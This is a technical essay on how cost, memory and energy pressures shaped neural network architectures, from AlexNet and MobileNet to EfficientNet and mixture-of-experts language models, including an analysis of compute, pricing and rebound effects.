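# How cost and energy pressure have shaped the design of neural networks

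## What a neural network costs to train and to run

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. Some of these numbers come from the input. The others, called parameters, are part of the network, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Neural networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after AlexNet won the field's main contest in 2012, and they later became the basis of the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents.

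Since then, engineers have steadily published architectures that do a job with less money, memory or electricity. Over the same years, the largest models have kept growing, and developers have spent more on them. People disagree about whether and how these trends are connected. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "cost", which covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

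### Parameters, compute and tokens

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a job needs. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), though older papers on image recognition count multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition.

A network with fewer parameters can need more computation. According to Sze and Yang's *Efficient Image Processing with Deep Neural Networks*, AlexNet has 61 million parameters and needs 724 million multiply-adds to classify one image. GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2014, has about a ninth as many parameters (7 million) but needs twice as many multiply-adds (1.43 billion). The amount of computation also depends on how often a network uses each parameter. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image, using the same few parameters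 thousands of times, while a fully connected layer uses each parameter once. AlexNet's convolutional layers hold only 2.3 million of its parameters but perform 666 million of its multiply-adds. Engineers should therefore focus on the fully connected layers to reduce file size and on the convolutional layers to reduce arithmetic.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token, so its compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses this estimate, with a correction for long texts. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so their total size doesn't determine their compute. For these models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats the total parameter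 count as a measure of stored capacity and the number of active parameters, those used for a single token, as the better guide to compute. The operator still has to keep the whole model in memory.

### Training once, serving many times

A developer pays to train a model once. Running the finished model for users, called serving or inference, adds a cost for every token. If training costs F dollars and serving costs c dollars per token, then a model that has handled n tokens has cost F + cn dollars, or F/n + c per token. With heavy use, F/n becomes small and the cost per token is close to c.

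A developer can use the same sum to decide whether a trade between training and running costs is worthwhile. If a design change adds $20 million to the training bill and cuts the cost of serving a million tokens by one dollar, it pays for itself after 20 trillion tokens. A developer who expects to serve fewer would lose money on the change.

To get from operations to dollars, one needs to know how fast the chips really work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this formula:

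cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for the main stage of training. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs about $37 million at 15% utilisation and $16 million at 35%.

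That covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes this run as the last step in a long process of experiments, and companies usually report the whole process as research and development, which can be a large expense. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, and Downing's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts its compute bill for the first half of that year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

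### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

A chip cannot multiply two numbers until it has fetched them, and fetching is often the dearer step. In 2014 the chip designer Mark Horowitz published a table of what basic operations cost in energy, which engineers still cite. These are some of its entries, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
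| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from main memory, off the chip | 640 |

Reading a number from main memory takes as much energy as 173 multiplications, while reading it from a small memory on the chip takes little more energy than one multiplication.

In the worst case, according to Sze and Yang, AlexNet's 724 million multiply-adds require 2,896 million trips to main memory. Each multiply-add needs four trips: three to read the parameter, the image value and the running sum, and one to write the new sum back. At 640 picojoules a trip, assuming a write uses as much energy as a read, the memory traffic takes about 1.9 joules, compared with 0.003 joules for the arithmetic. Sensible chips avoid this by storing parameters and pixels on the chip, since a network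 uses the same ones many times. Eyeriss, a chip that Sze and her collaborators built for such networks, cut traffic to main memory 1,400-fold by reusing data.

This method is harder to apply to large language models because their parameters do not fit on the chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. The chip has to read all 14 gigabytes to write one token, which uses 2.24 joules at 20 picojoules per bit. The 7 billion multiply-adds use about 0.01 joules, based on Horowitz's figures for 16-bit numbers.

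The paper calls those 2.24 joules a floor that better arithmetic units cannot lower. That is right for one person running a model on a laptop, but a data centre can go below it in two ways. It can read the parameters once and apply them to many users' tokens together, so 32 users would share the 2.24 joules at 0.07 each. It also uses memory that needs less energy per read. The power and speed that Ma and Patterson (2026) give in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* for the newest high-bandwidth memory, the kind mounted beside AI chips, imply about 100 picojoules to read 32 bits. Horowitz's figure of 640 is therefore too high for today's data centres, though a read still uses far more energy than a multiplication. The chip must also read a separate attention cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, for each conversation, and users cannot share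 that energy.

Time matters as much as energy, because a chip's rent is the same whether its arithmetic units are working or idle. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, divide serving into two phases. While a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, and arithmetic usually limits its speed. While it writes, it produces one token at a time, and memory limits its speed. Chip improvements have favored the first phase. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow in and out, rose only 17-fold. The gap in energy use between arithmetic and memory has also widened. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy for a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules between two generations of chip manufacturing, while the energy for a read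 from ordinary main memory hardly changed.

The number of operations a network performs can be a poor guide to its cost. Halving the FLOPs saves less than half the money if memory was the bottleneck, and may save nothing if the new design moves more data than the old one.

### Three meanings of "cheaper"

Most comparisons of language models start with the price per token because that is what providers publish, but this price is only loosely tied to the cost of the computation. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different prices, and attributed prices to architecture, operating cost, capacity planning and market positioning.

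"Cheaper" can also mean that a fixed level of capability, such as a score on a test, costs less to reach with the cheapest model that can reach it. Progress in training can be measured in a similar way. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model to a given level had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16 to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Part of the gap is probably because the later estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's first pass through a huge body of text.

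What a user pays for a finished task depends on how many tokens the model uses. Many models now write a long stretch of hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and providers charge for this reasoning too. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden tokens made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same competition problem about a lottery, and both found the right answer, 116.

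| | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash's price per token was less than a quarter of the other model's, but it cost more than two and a half times as much to do the task. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. When Chen and colleagues removed the hidden tokens from the bills, 70% of these reversals disappeared. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) puts the share at about one in three in a later version of the study, with 336 comparisons. The model with the lower listed price is still usually cheaper to run, but listed prices are a poor guide to the size of the bill.

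Cost also depends on how a user organises the work. In tests at October 2026 prices, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that using several cooperating agents instead of one on a data-analysis task multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models, even though the price per token was the same.

The cost of running a model also includes its failed attempts. If a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs two cents an attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs an average of four cents per success, more than a model that costs three cents an attempt and always succeeds.

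### Where a saving goes

A simple identity connects the cost of one use to the total:

total compute = units of use × compute per unit

Total compute is the compute per unit multiplied by the number of units, where a unit can be a token, an image or a finished task. This is true by definition and isn't evidence about causes, but it means that halving the compute per unit halves the total only if use stays the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold within a year, while their arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Total arithmetic capacity therefore grew even though each unit of it supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

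Imagine a provider with 1,000 chips whose engineers find a way to halve the compute per token. It has four options, and can mix them:

- It can pocket the gain, give up 500 chips and charge what it charged before. The research firm Gartner expects something of the kind. It forecasts that serving a very large model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, and that they will keep much of the difference, R&D World reports.
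- It can cut its prices. Total compute then depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If the price falls in step with the compute per token and the elasticity is above one, the provider ends up needing more than 1,000 chips.
- It can serve more, keeping every chip busy with twice as many tokens. This is the easy choice for a provider that has been turning customers away or rationing them. For the industry as a whole, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes use as growing faster than compute gets cheaper, so that spending climbs.
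- It can build bigger, and offer a model with twice the active parameters at the old compute per token. Ma and Patterson describe mixture of experts in much these terms, as a way to make models far larger for a modest rise in training cost.

"Rebound" is economists' term for the part of an expected saving that is lost to extra use. Of the four options, only taking the gain as a saving is sure to lower the total.

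### Three views of the history

Some observers hold that cost pressure produces cheaper models, because limits on money, chips, memory or electricity give engineers a reason to look for efficient designs. On this view, the most efficient designs should appear where the limits are tightest. The favourite example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million while American export controls restricted the chips it could buy. Some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects that conclusion, arguing that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the controls that let chips as capable as American ones into China.

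Others accept that designs have become more efficient but deny that this lowers anyone's spending. They argue that a more efficient method gives a developer more reason to buy chips, because each chip now produces more, so the savings go into larger models or wider use. As a precedent, Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers nevertheless rose from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000. That share did not keep rising, which weakens the precedent.

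On the remaining view, engineers adopt whatever performs best on the available chips at the largest scale they can reach, and a lower cost per unit of performance is a by-product. The research group MIT FutureTech tested a range of algorithmic innovations and found that most gave small gains, less than tenfold combined. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from a few innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI likewise found that the biggest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. These findings are good evidence that efficiency depends on scale, but weaker evidence that engineers were indifferent to cost, since a method that helps most at large scale is attractive partly because large scale is expensive.

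Views differ on questions that evidence can at least narrow. Does the training budget or the serving bill put more pressure on developers, and does that pressure make models larger or smaller? Did the shortage of chips in China cause the efficient designs developed there, or would they have appeared anyway? Has the price of a given level of capability fallen, and if so, has total spending fallen too? Has concern about energy and climate ever changed a design by itself, given that designs that save electricity nearly always save money too?

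## Cost pressure as a source of cheaper designs: image recognition and phones

Economists had a theory of how scarcity affects invention long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. In 1962 the economic historian John Habakkuk used this theory, called induced innovation, to explain why American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century. American workers were scarce and expensive, so manufacturers had more reason to replace them with machines.

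According to the view that cost pressure produces cheaper models, engineers look for designs that use less of whichever input is scarce, which here is memory, arithmetic or electricity instead of labour. Image recognition is a good place to test this view because researchers usually published the reasons for their designs and measured most of them on the same task, sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

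### When scarcity encourages invention

Hicks's argument does not hold in every case. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu showed in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2009) that scarce labour encourages technological progress if the new technology lowers the value of an extra worker, as a machine can when it takes over a worker's task, and discourages it if the technology raises that value.

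The same condition applies to computing. Suppose a phone has to recognise objects with some fixed accuracy. A design that does this with an eighth of the arithmetic makes extra arithmetic less valuable to the phone's maker, so a slow processor is a reason to look for such a design. But a design that turns any amount of extra arithmetic into extra accuracy makes each chip more valuable, and a developer with few chips has less to gain from it than a developer with many.

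Acemoglu had earlier described another influence, the market size effect, in *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001). Inventors also favour technologies that work with abundant inputs, because those technologies will have more users. A phone has little computing power, but there are billions of phones, so scarcity and market size both encourage designs for them. The many networks small enough to run on phones are good evidence that engineers respond to incentives, but it is hard to tell from them which incentive mattered more.

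### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

Limited memory shaped the design of AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it on Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which had only 3 gigabytes of memory each. The 1.2 million training images were enough to train networks too big to fit on one card, so the researchers put half of the network on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

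Splitting AlexNet across two graphics cards changed its architecture. A convolutional layer produces a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responded at each position in the image. AlexNet's first layer produces 96 channels, but each filter in the second layer uses only the 48 on its own card. This halves the second layer's parameters, from about 614,000 to 307,000.

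Limited hardware led the team to an economical layout, which they used to build a larger network across two cards. Its error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and it took slightly less time to train. Training still took five to six days. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the network's size was limited by memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve the results.

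In *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), Google researchers Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed most of their networks to use no more than 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. They did not want the networks to be a "purely academic curiosity", and they noted that power and memory use were becoming more important as computing moved to phones and other small devices.

GoogLeNet, their contest entry, consists mostly of modules that apply small and large filters side by side. The large filters are expensive, so the designers put 1×1 filters in front of them. A 1×1 filter looks at a single position and mixes its channels, and a few such filters can condense many channels into a few. In the first of these modules, the input has 192 channels of 28×28 numbers, and 32 filters of size 5×5 have to process it. Done directly, this takes

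28 × 28 × 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 ≈ 120 million multiply-adds.

GoogLeNet first condenses the 192 channels to 16, which takes 2.4 million multiply-adds, and then applies the 5×5 filters to those 16, which takes 10 million. The total is about a tenth of the multiply-adds needed to apply the filters to all 192 channels.

The designers used the saving to make the network deeper and wider. GoogLeNet has 22 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Sze and Yang put its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, at 6.7%, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues also reported that the same method could produce networks two to three times faster than others of similar accuracy. They claimed that GoogLeNet has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but their layer-by-layer count supports only nine times fewer.

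Fifteen months later, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), some of the same researchers presented a successor that used 5 billion multiply-adds, more than three times the earlier budget. Their stated aim was now to use the added computation as efficiently as possible, though they still gave phones as one reason to keep networks small.

### SqueezeNet saved memory and spent arithmetic

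Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed *SqueezeNet* to match AlexNet's accuracy with as few parameters as possible, and gave three reasons for wanting a small network. When many servers train a network together, the data they exchange grows with the number of parameters. A carmaker that updates its cars over the air has to send the whole network to each car, which for AlexNet means 240 megabytes. And some programmable chips have less than 10 megabytes of memory on board and none outside, so a network small enough to fit on the chip could avoid slow, energy-hungry reads from main memory.

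SqueezeNet uses 1×1 filters much as GoogLeNet does. Its first module receives 96 channels and reduces them to 16. It then applies 64 filters of size 1×1 and 64 of size 3×3 to those 16, which gives 128 channels. The module has 11,920 parameters, while an ordinary layer of 3×3 filters from 96 channels to 128 would have about 110,700. The whole network is as accurate as AlexNet but takes up 4.8 megabytes, a fiftieth of AlexNet's size. Removing the least useful parameters and storing the rest with fewer bits brought it below half a megabyte.

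SqueezeNet needs more arithmetic than AlexNet. A Google team counted 1.7 billion multiply-adds per image for SqueezeNet the following year, against 720 million for AlexNet. One cause is that SqueezeNet shrinks the image only late in the network, which helps accuracy but means that each filter is applied at more positions. *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (2017), a later paper by the same group, explains that model size was at first their only metric. As induced innovation would predict, the design reduced the quantity the group measured, while the amount of arithmetic rose.

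### How MobileNet saves arithmetic

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed the networks in *MobileNets* for robots, self-driving cars and augmented reality, which have to respond quickly on limited hardware. They pointed out that many papers on small networks considered only size, not speed.

Their saving comes from splitting one operation into two. Suppose a layer receives M channels, each a grid of F×F numbers, and produces N channels of the same size with filters that are K numbers wide and K high. An ordinary filter covers K×K positions in all M channels at once, so one output number takes K × K × M multiply-adds. The layer produces F × F × N such numbers, which gives

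ordinary convolution: K² × M × N × F²

An ordinary filter does two jobs: it looks for a pattern in space and it combines channels. A depthwise separable convolution does them in turn. The depthwise step gives each input channel a single K×K filter of its own and combines nothing. The pointwise step then uses N filters of size 1×1 to combine the channels:

depthwise step: K² × M × F²
pointwise step: M × N × F²

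Dividing the sum of the two steps by the cost of the ordinary layer gives

(K² × M × F² + M × N × F²) ÷ (K² × M × N × F²) = 1/N + 1/K²

With 256 output channels and 3×3 filters, a depthwise separable convolution needs 1/256 + 1/9 ≈ 0.115 of the arithmetic of a standard convolution, or about 8.7 times less. Adding channels barely increases the saving, because 1/256 is already small next to 1/9, and with 3×3 filters the saving always stays below ninefold. In one typical MobileNet layer, with 512 channels in and out and a 14×14 grid, the count falls from 462 million multiply-adds to 52.3 million, and the pointwise step accounts for 98% of those that remain.

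The split costs some accuracy, since the network can no longer learn a separate spatial pattern for every pair of input and output channels. Howard and colleagues measured the loss by training the same network both ways. Their comparisons, with accuracy as the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess is right, include these:

| Network | Accuracy | Multiply-adds (millions) | Parameters (millions) |
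|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.2% | 720 | 60 |
| SqueezeNet | 57.5% | 1,700 | 1.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 1,550 | 6.8 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 15,300 | 138 |
| MobileNet with ordinary convolutions | 71.7% | 4,866 | 29.3 |
| MobileNet | 70.6% | 569 | 4.2 |
| MobileNet, half width, smaller images | 60.2% | 76 | 1.32 |

VGG-16, a large network from 2014, is 0.9 points more accurate than MobileNet but uses 27 times as much arithmetic. Separable convolutions account for only part of the difference in arithmetic. A version of MobileNet with ordinary convolutions matches VGG-16's accuracy with about a third of the arithmetic because it has a better layout. Replacing the ordinary convolutions with separable ones cuts the arithmetic by a further factor of 8.6 and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

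Howard and colleagues also provided two settings, one that reduces the number of channels in every layer and one that shrinks the input image, so that developers could choose a network to suit a device. The smallest network they reported for full-size images uses 41 million multiply-adds per image and classifies half the photographs correctly.

Besides cost, privacy and delay were reasons to run networks on phones. Communications of the ACM's *Shrinking Artificial Intelligence* mentions that people are uneasy about sending recordings of their conversations to a company's servers, and that a self-driving car cannot wait for data to travel to a data centre and back. Either problem would have created demand for small networks even if servers had been free.

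### From counting operations to timing phones

The number of operations a network performs is an unreliable guide to its speed. In tests on Google's Pixel phone, MobileNet needed 575 million multiply-adds and took 113 milliseconds per image, while NASNet, designed by a computer search, needed 564 million and took 183 milliseconds. In *MnasNet* (2018), Mingxing Tan and colleagues at Google therefore used a search that measured each candidate network's speed on the phone itself.

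Their program proposed a network, trained it briefly, ran it on a real Pixel phone and scored it by

accuracy × (latency ÷ target latency)^−0.07

where latency is the time the phone takes for one image. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb. The researchers had seen that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% of its value. Since 2^−0.07 is about 0.95, and 0.95 × 1.05 is about 1, a network that makes this usual trade gets the same score as before. The search favours networks that beat the usual trade.

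The program tried about 8,000 networks in 4.5 days on 64 of Google's own AI processors, and the researchers fully trained the best 15. One of these classified 75.2% of the photographs correctly, taking 78 milliseconds per image. An enlarged version of MobileNetV2, the best hand-designed family at the time, classified 74.7% correctly and took 143 milliseconds. The search used 288 processor-days, but Google had to run it only once, while every phone that runs the network saves time on every image.

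Why do networks with equal arithmetic run at such different speeds? Much of the answer is memory traffic. Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024), in *MobileNetV4*, used a simple model of it. A chip calculates and moves data at roughly the same time, so each layer takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (multiply-adds ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

What matters is how many multiply-adds the chip can do in the time it takes to move one byte. The number is low for an ordinary phone processor and high for an AI accelerator, and Qin and colleagues considered values from 0 to 500. Applying their formula to the MobileNet layer above, with one byte per number and counting the parameters, inputs and outputs of each step, gives these times, in units of a million multiply-adds at full speed:

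| Multiply-adds per byte moved | Ordinary convolution | Separable convolution | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 462 | 52 | 8.8× |
| 100 | 462 | 72 | 6.4× |
| 500 | 1,280 | 334 | 3.8× |

The separable layer is still faster on every chip, but on the most arithmetic-heavy one it loses more than half its advantage. The depthwise step does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the chip spends its time waiting for data. GoogLeNet's successors had a related problem. According to *The Ramifications of Making Deep Neural Networks Compact* (2020), replacing large filters with several small ones cuts arithmetic but creates more intermediate results to store and move. An Nvidia P100 chip could process 128 images at a time with GoogLeNet but ran out of memory with Inception-V2.

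Qin and colleagues responded by using big, arithmetic-heavy layers at the start of their networks, where an accelerator can handle them efficiently. This is some of the best evidence for induced innovation in this history, because designs changed as different resources became scarce. Engineers reduced arithmetic when it was the scarce resource on phones, then began to use more of it and reduce memory traffic instead once accelerators had made arithmetic plentiful. The episode also supports the rival view that hardware determines which designs succeed, since a design that suited one chip was less competitive on the next.

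### EfficientNet: one recipe, small and large

By 2019 developers with more computing power could make a network deeper (more layers), wider (more channels per layer) or able to take in larger images, but most changed only one of the three. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) found that increasing any one alone brings diminishing returns and that increasing all three in fixed proportion works better. With larger images, for example, a network needs more layers to take in the same share of the picture.

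They began with a small network, EfficientNet-B0, from a search much like the one for MnasNet, except that it penalised arithmetic instead of latency because they had no particular device in mind. Then they looked for the best way to spend about twice the arithmetic. The answer was to multiply the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. Arithmetic grows in proportion to depth but to the square of width, because a wider layer has more channels both coming in and going out. It also grows with the square of resolution, because an image has height and width. One step therefore multiplies the arithmetic by

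1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92

Seven steps of the scaling recipe increase the computation about 96-fold. EfficientNet-B0 needs 0.39 billion multiply-adds, so a network seven steps up should need about 37 billion, which matches EfficientNet-B7.

Scaling B0 up to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds by increasing depth, width or resolution alone gave an accuracy of about 79%, while increasing all three together gave 81.1% for about the same amount of arithmetic.

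| Network | Accuracy | Multiply-adds (billions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 0.39 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 4.1 | 26 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.1% | 0.70 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 11 | 60 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | 37 | 66 |
| GPipe | 84.3% | not given | 557 |

Developers satisfied with the accuracy of ResNet-152, a standard network from 2015, could switch to EfficientNet-B1 and use a sixteenth of the arithmetic. Those who wanted the highest accuracy could use B7, which matched GPipe, the best network of the day, with an eighth of its parameters. On a single processor core, B7 took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 19 for GPipe. But B7 needed nine times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50, so for anyone who moved from ResNet-50 to B7, the rebound in computation more than cancelled the saving from the more efficient design.

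Tan and Le presented efficiency as the way to keep making networks bigger. GPipe was so large that its developers had to split it across several chips, and the EfficientNet paper argues that "we have already hit the hardware memory limit", so further gains in accuracy would need better efficiency. Like Hicks's reasoning, this starts from scarcity, but it ends with a bigger network. The same recipe therefore produced small networks that support the view that cost pressure yields cheaper designs, and large ones that support the view that developers use the savings to build bigger networks.

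### What the savings became

Since 2017, Google has developed both smaller and larger neural networks for phones. The smallest MobileNetV4 classifies 73.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 0.2 billion multiply-adds. It is more accurate than the original MobileNet and uses about a third of the arithmetic. The most accurate MobileNetV4 includes attention layers. A large version without them uses 6 billion multiply-adds, ten times as many as the original MobileNet, but takes only 2.35 milliseconds to run on a Pixel 8's accelerator.

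Better chips account for much of that speed. The enlarged MobileNetV2 that took 143 milliseconds on a processor core of the first Pixel takes 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12, according to *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026). Designers used the new speed to raise accuracy. EfficientFormer-L1 also takes 1.6 milliseconds but classifies 79.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.7% for the enlarged MobileNetV2, and has nearly twice as many parameters.

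At the other end, the largest vision networks have grown far beyond those of the 2010s. Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) has 7 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as AlexNet, and learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled Instagram images. An earlier Google network, ViT-22B, is larger still. Siméoni and colleagues reported that accuracy on ImageNet classification had levelled off in recent years and that DINOv3's clearest gains came on tasks that need detail at every point of an image, such as outlining objects. This may explain why the savings from efficient designs lasted in some places and disappeared in others. Once extra computation stopped improving classification, a classifier could use less of it without losing accuracy, while harder tasks still benefited from a larger network.

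Engineers now use large networks to train small ones through distillation, in which the small network learns to imitate the large one's outputs. Howard and colleagues did this in 2017, when they replaced a face-analysis network with a MobileNet that scored almost the same and used 1% of the arithmetic. Meta distilled its 7-billion-parameter network into a family of smaller ones, and the 300-million-parameter version performs close to the original on many tasks. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) reports that the smallest ViT model in the family has 21.6 million parameters, and uses it in a system that monitors farm animals. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision models on ultrasound images, uses four of the distilled versions as a strong general-purpose baseline.

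The most accurate version of MobileNetV4 reaches 83.4% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone and 87% when it also learns from a larger network and extra data. The larger network, called the teacher, is half a percentage point more accurate but does 39 times as much arithmetic. Training the teacher first adds to the cost of developing the small network, but this can be worthwhile because one teacher can train many small networks, each of which may run on millions of devices.

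In 2026 the pressure on phones has shifted to the vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into something a language model can read. Many phone models now combine the two. Maniadis Metaxas et al. (2026), in *UltraViT*, noted that developers had shrunk the language models to as little as half a billion parameters, while most kept the same 400-million-parameter encoder, SigLIP. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a large image, the encoder can take nearly half the total running time on a phone, so they designed a faster one. *Phase Matters* (2026) measured several encoders on one phone chip and found that they took between 14.3 and 103.5 milliseconds on its AI accelerator. The accelerator was 1.7 to 6.9 times as fast as the chip's graphics processor and 20 to 45 times as fast as its CPU. Older designs remain in use for simpler jobs. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of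 Edge Vision Deployment* (November 2026) lists MobileNet, GoogLeNet and MnasNet among the networks that engineers commonly test on small devices.

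## Cost pressure as a source of cheaper designs: using part of a network at a time

Networks such as MobileNet reduced the arithmetic in each layer but still ran the whole network on every image. Mixture-of-experts models instead save arithmetic by running only a small part of the network for each token.

The idea of using part of a network at a time dates from the early 1990s, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, were the first to make it work at large scale in language models. They wanted to address the cost of ordinary networks, which use every parameter for every example. The number of parameters limits how much a network can learn, but doubling both the model and the training data costs about four times as much. The Google team noted that computing power was not growing fast enough to meet such demand.

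### How a token reaches its experts

Most language models today are Transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many networks of the same shape, called experts, each with its own parameters.

Inside the model, each token is a list of several thousand numbers. A small component called the router handles it in four steps:

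1. It multiplies the token's list by a list of its own for each expert, which gives one score per expert.
2. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. It keeps the k largest shares and ignores the other experts.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their shares.

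With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, the shares are 64%, 23%, 10% and 3%. If k is two, only the first two experts run, and many designs rescale their shares to 73% and 27%. Training sets the router's parameters along with all the others, and the experts come to specialise in particular kinds of words and meanings without anyone assigning them roles in advance.

Without something to balance the load, a router sends most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that this imbalance reinforces itself, because those experts get more training, improve faster and so receive still more tokens. It also wastes hardware, because the experts are on different chips and the other chips sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

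Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, capped the number of tokens an expert may take. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, wrote the cap as

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process at most 80 tokens. Tokens over that limit skip the layer and continue unchanged. This usually happened to less than 1% of tokens. A higher capacity factor means fewer tokens skip the layer, but it wastes memory and computation on unused slots.

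Fedus and colleagues also added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = 0.01 × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f the fraction of tokens that each expert received and P the average share that the router gave it. With four experts, the part after 0.01 equals 1 when the load is even and 4 when one expert gets everything. But a strong penalty harms the model, because the router then has to balance the load as well as choose good experts. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (2024) described a gentler method, which adds a number called a bias to each expert's score only when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

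### Arithmetic follows active parameters, memory follows the total

If a layer has N experts with S parameters each, and every token uses k of them, then

arithmetic per token ≈ k × S multiply-adds
memory = N × S parameters

Adding experts increases the number of parameters a model stores but leaves the number each token uses almost unchanged. DeepSeek (2026) reports the dimensions needed to calculate both numbers for V4-Pro, its largest V4 model. Each layer has 384 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. An expert has about 66 million parameters. A token uses six of the 384 and the shared one, so it needs 462 million of the layer's 25.4 billion expert parameters, or 1.8%. Over 61 layers, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters.

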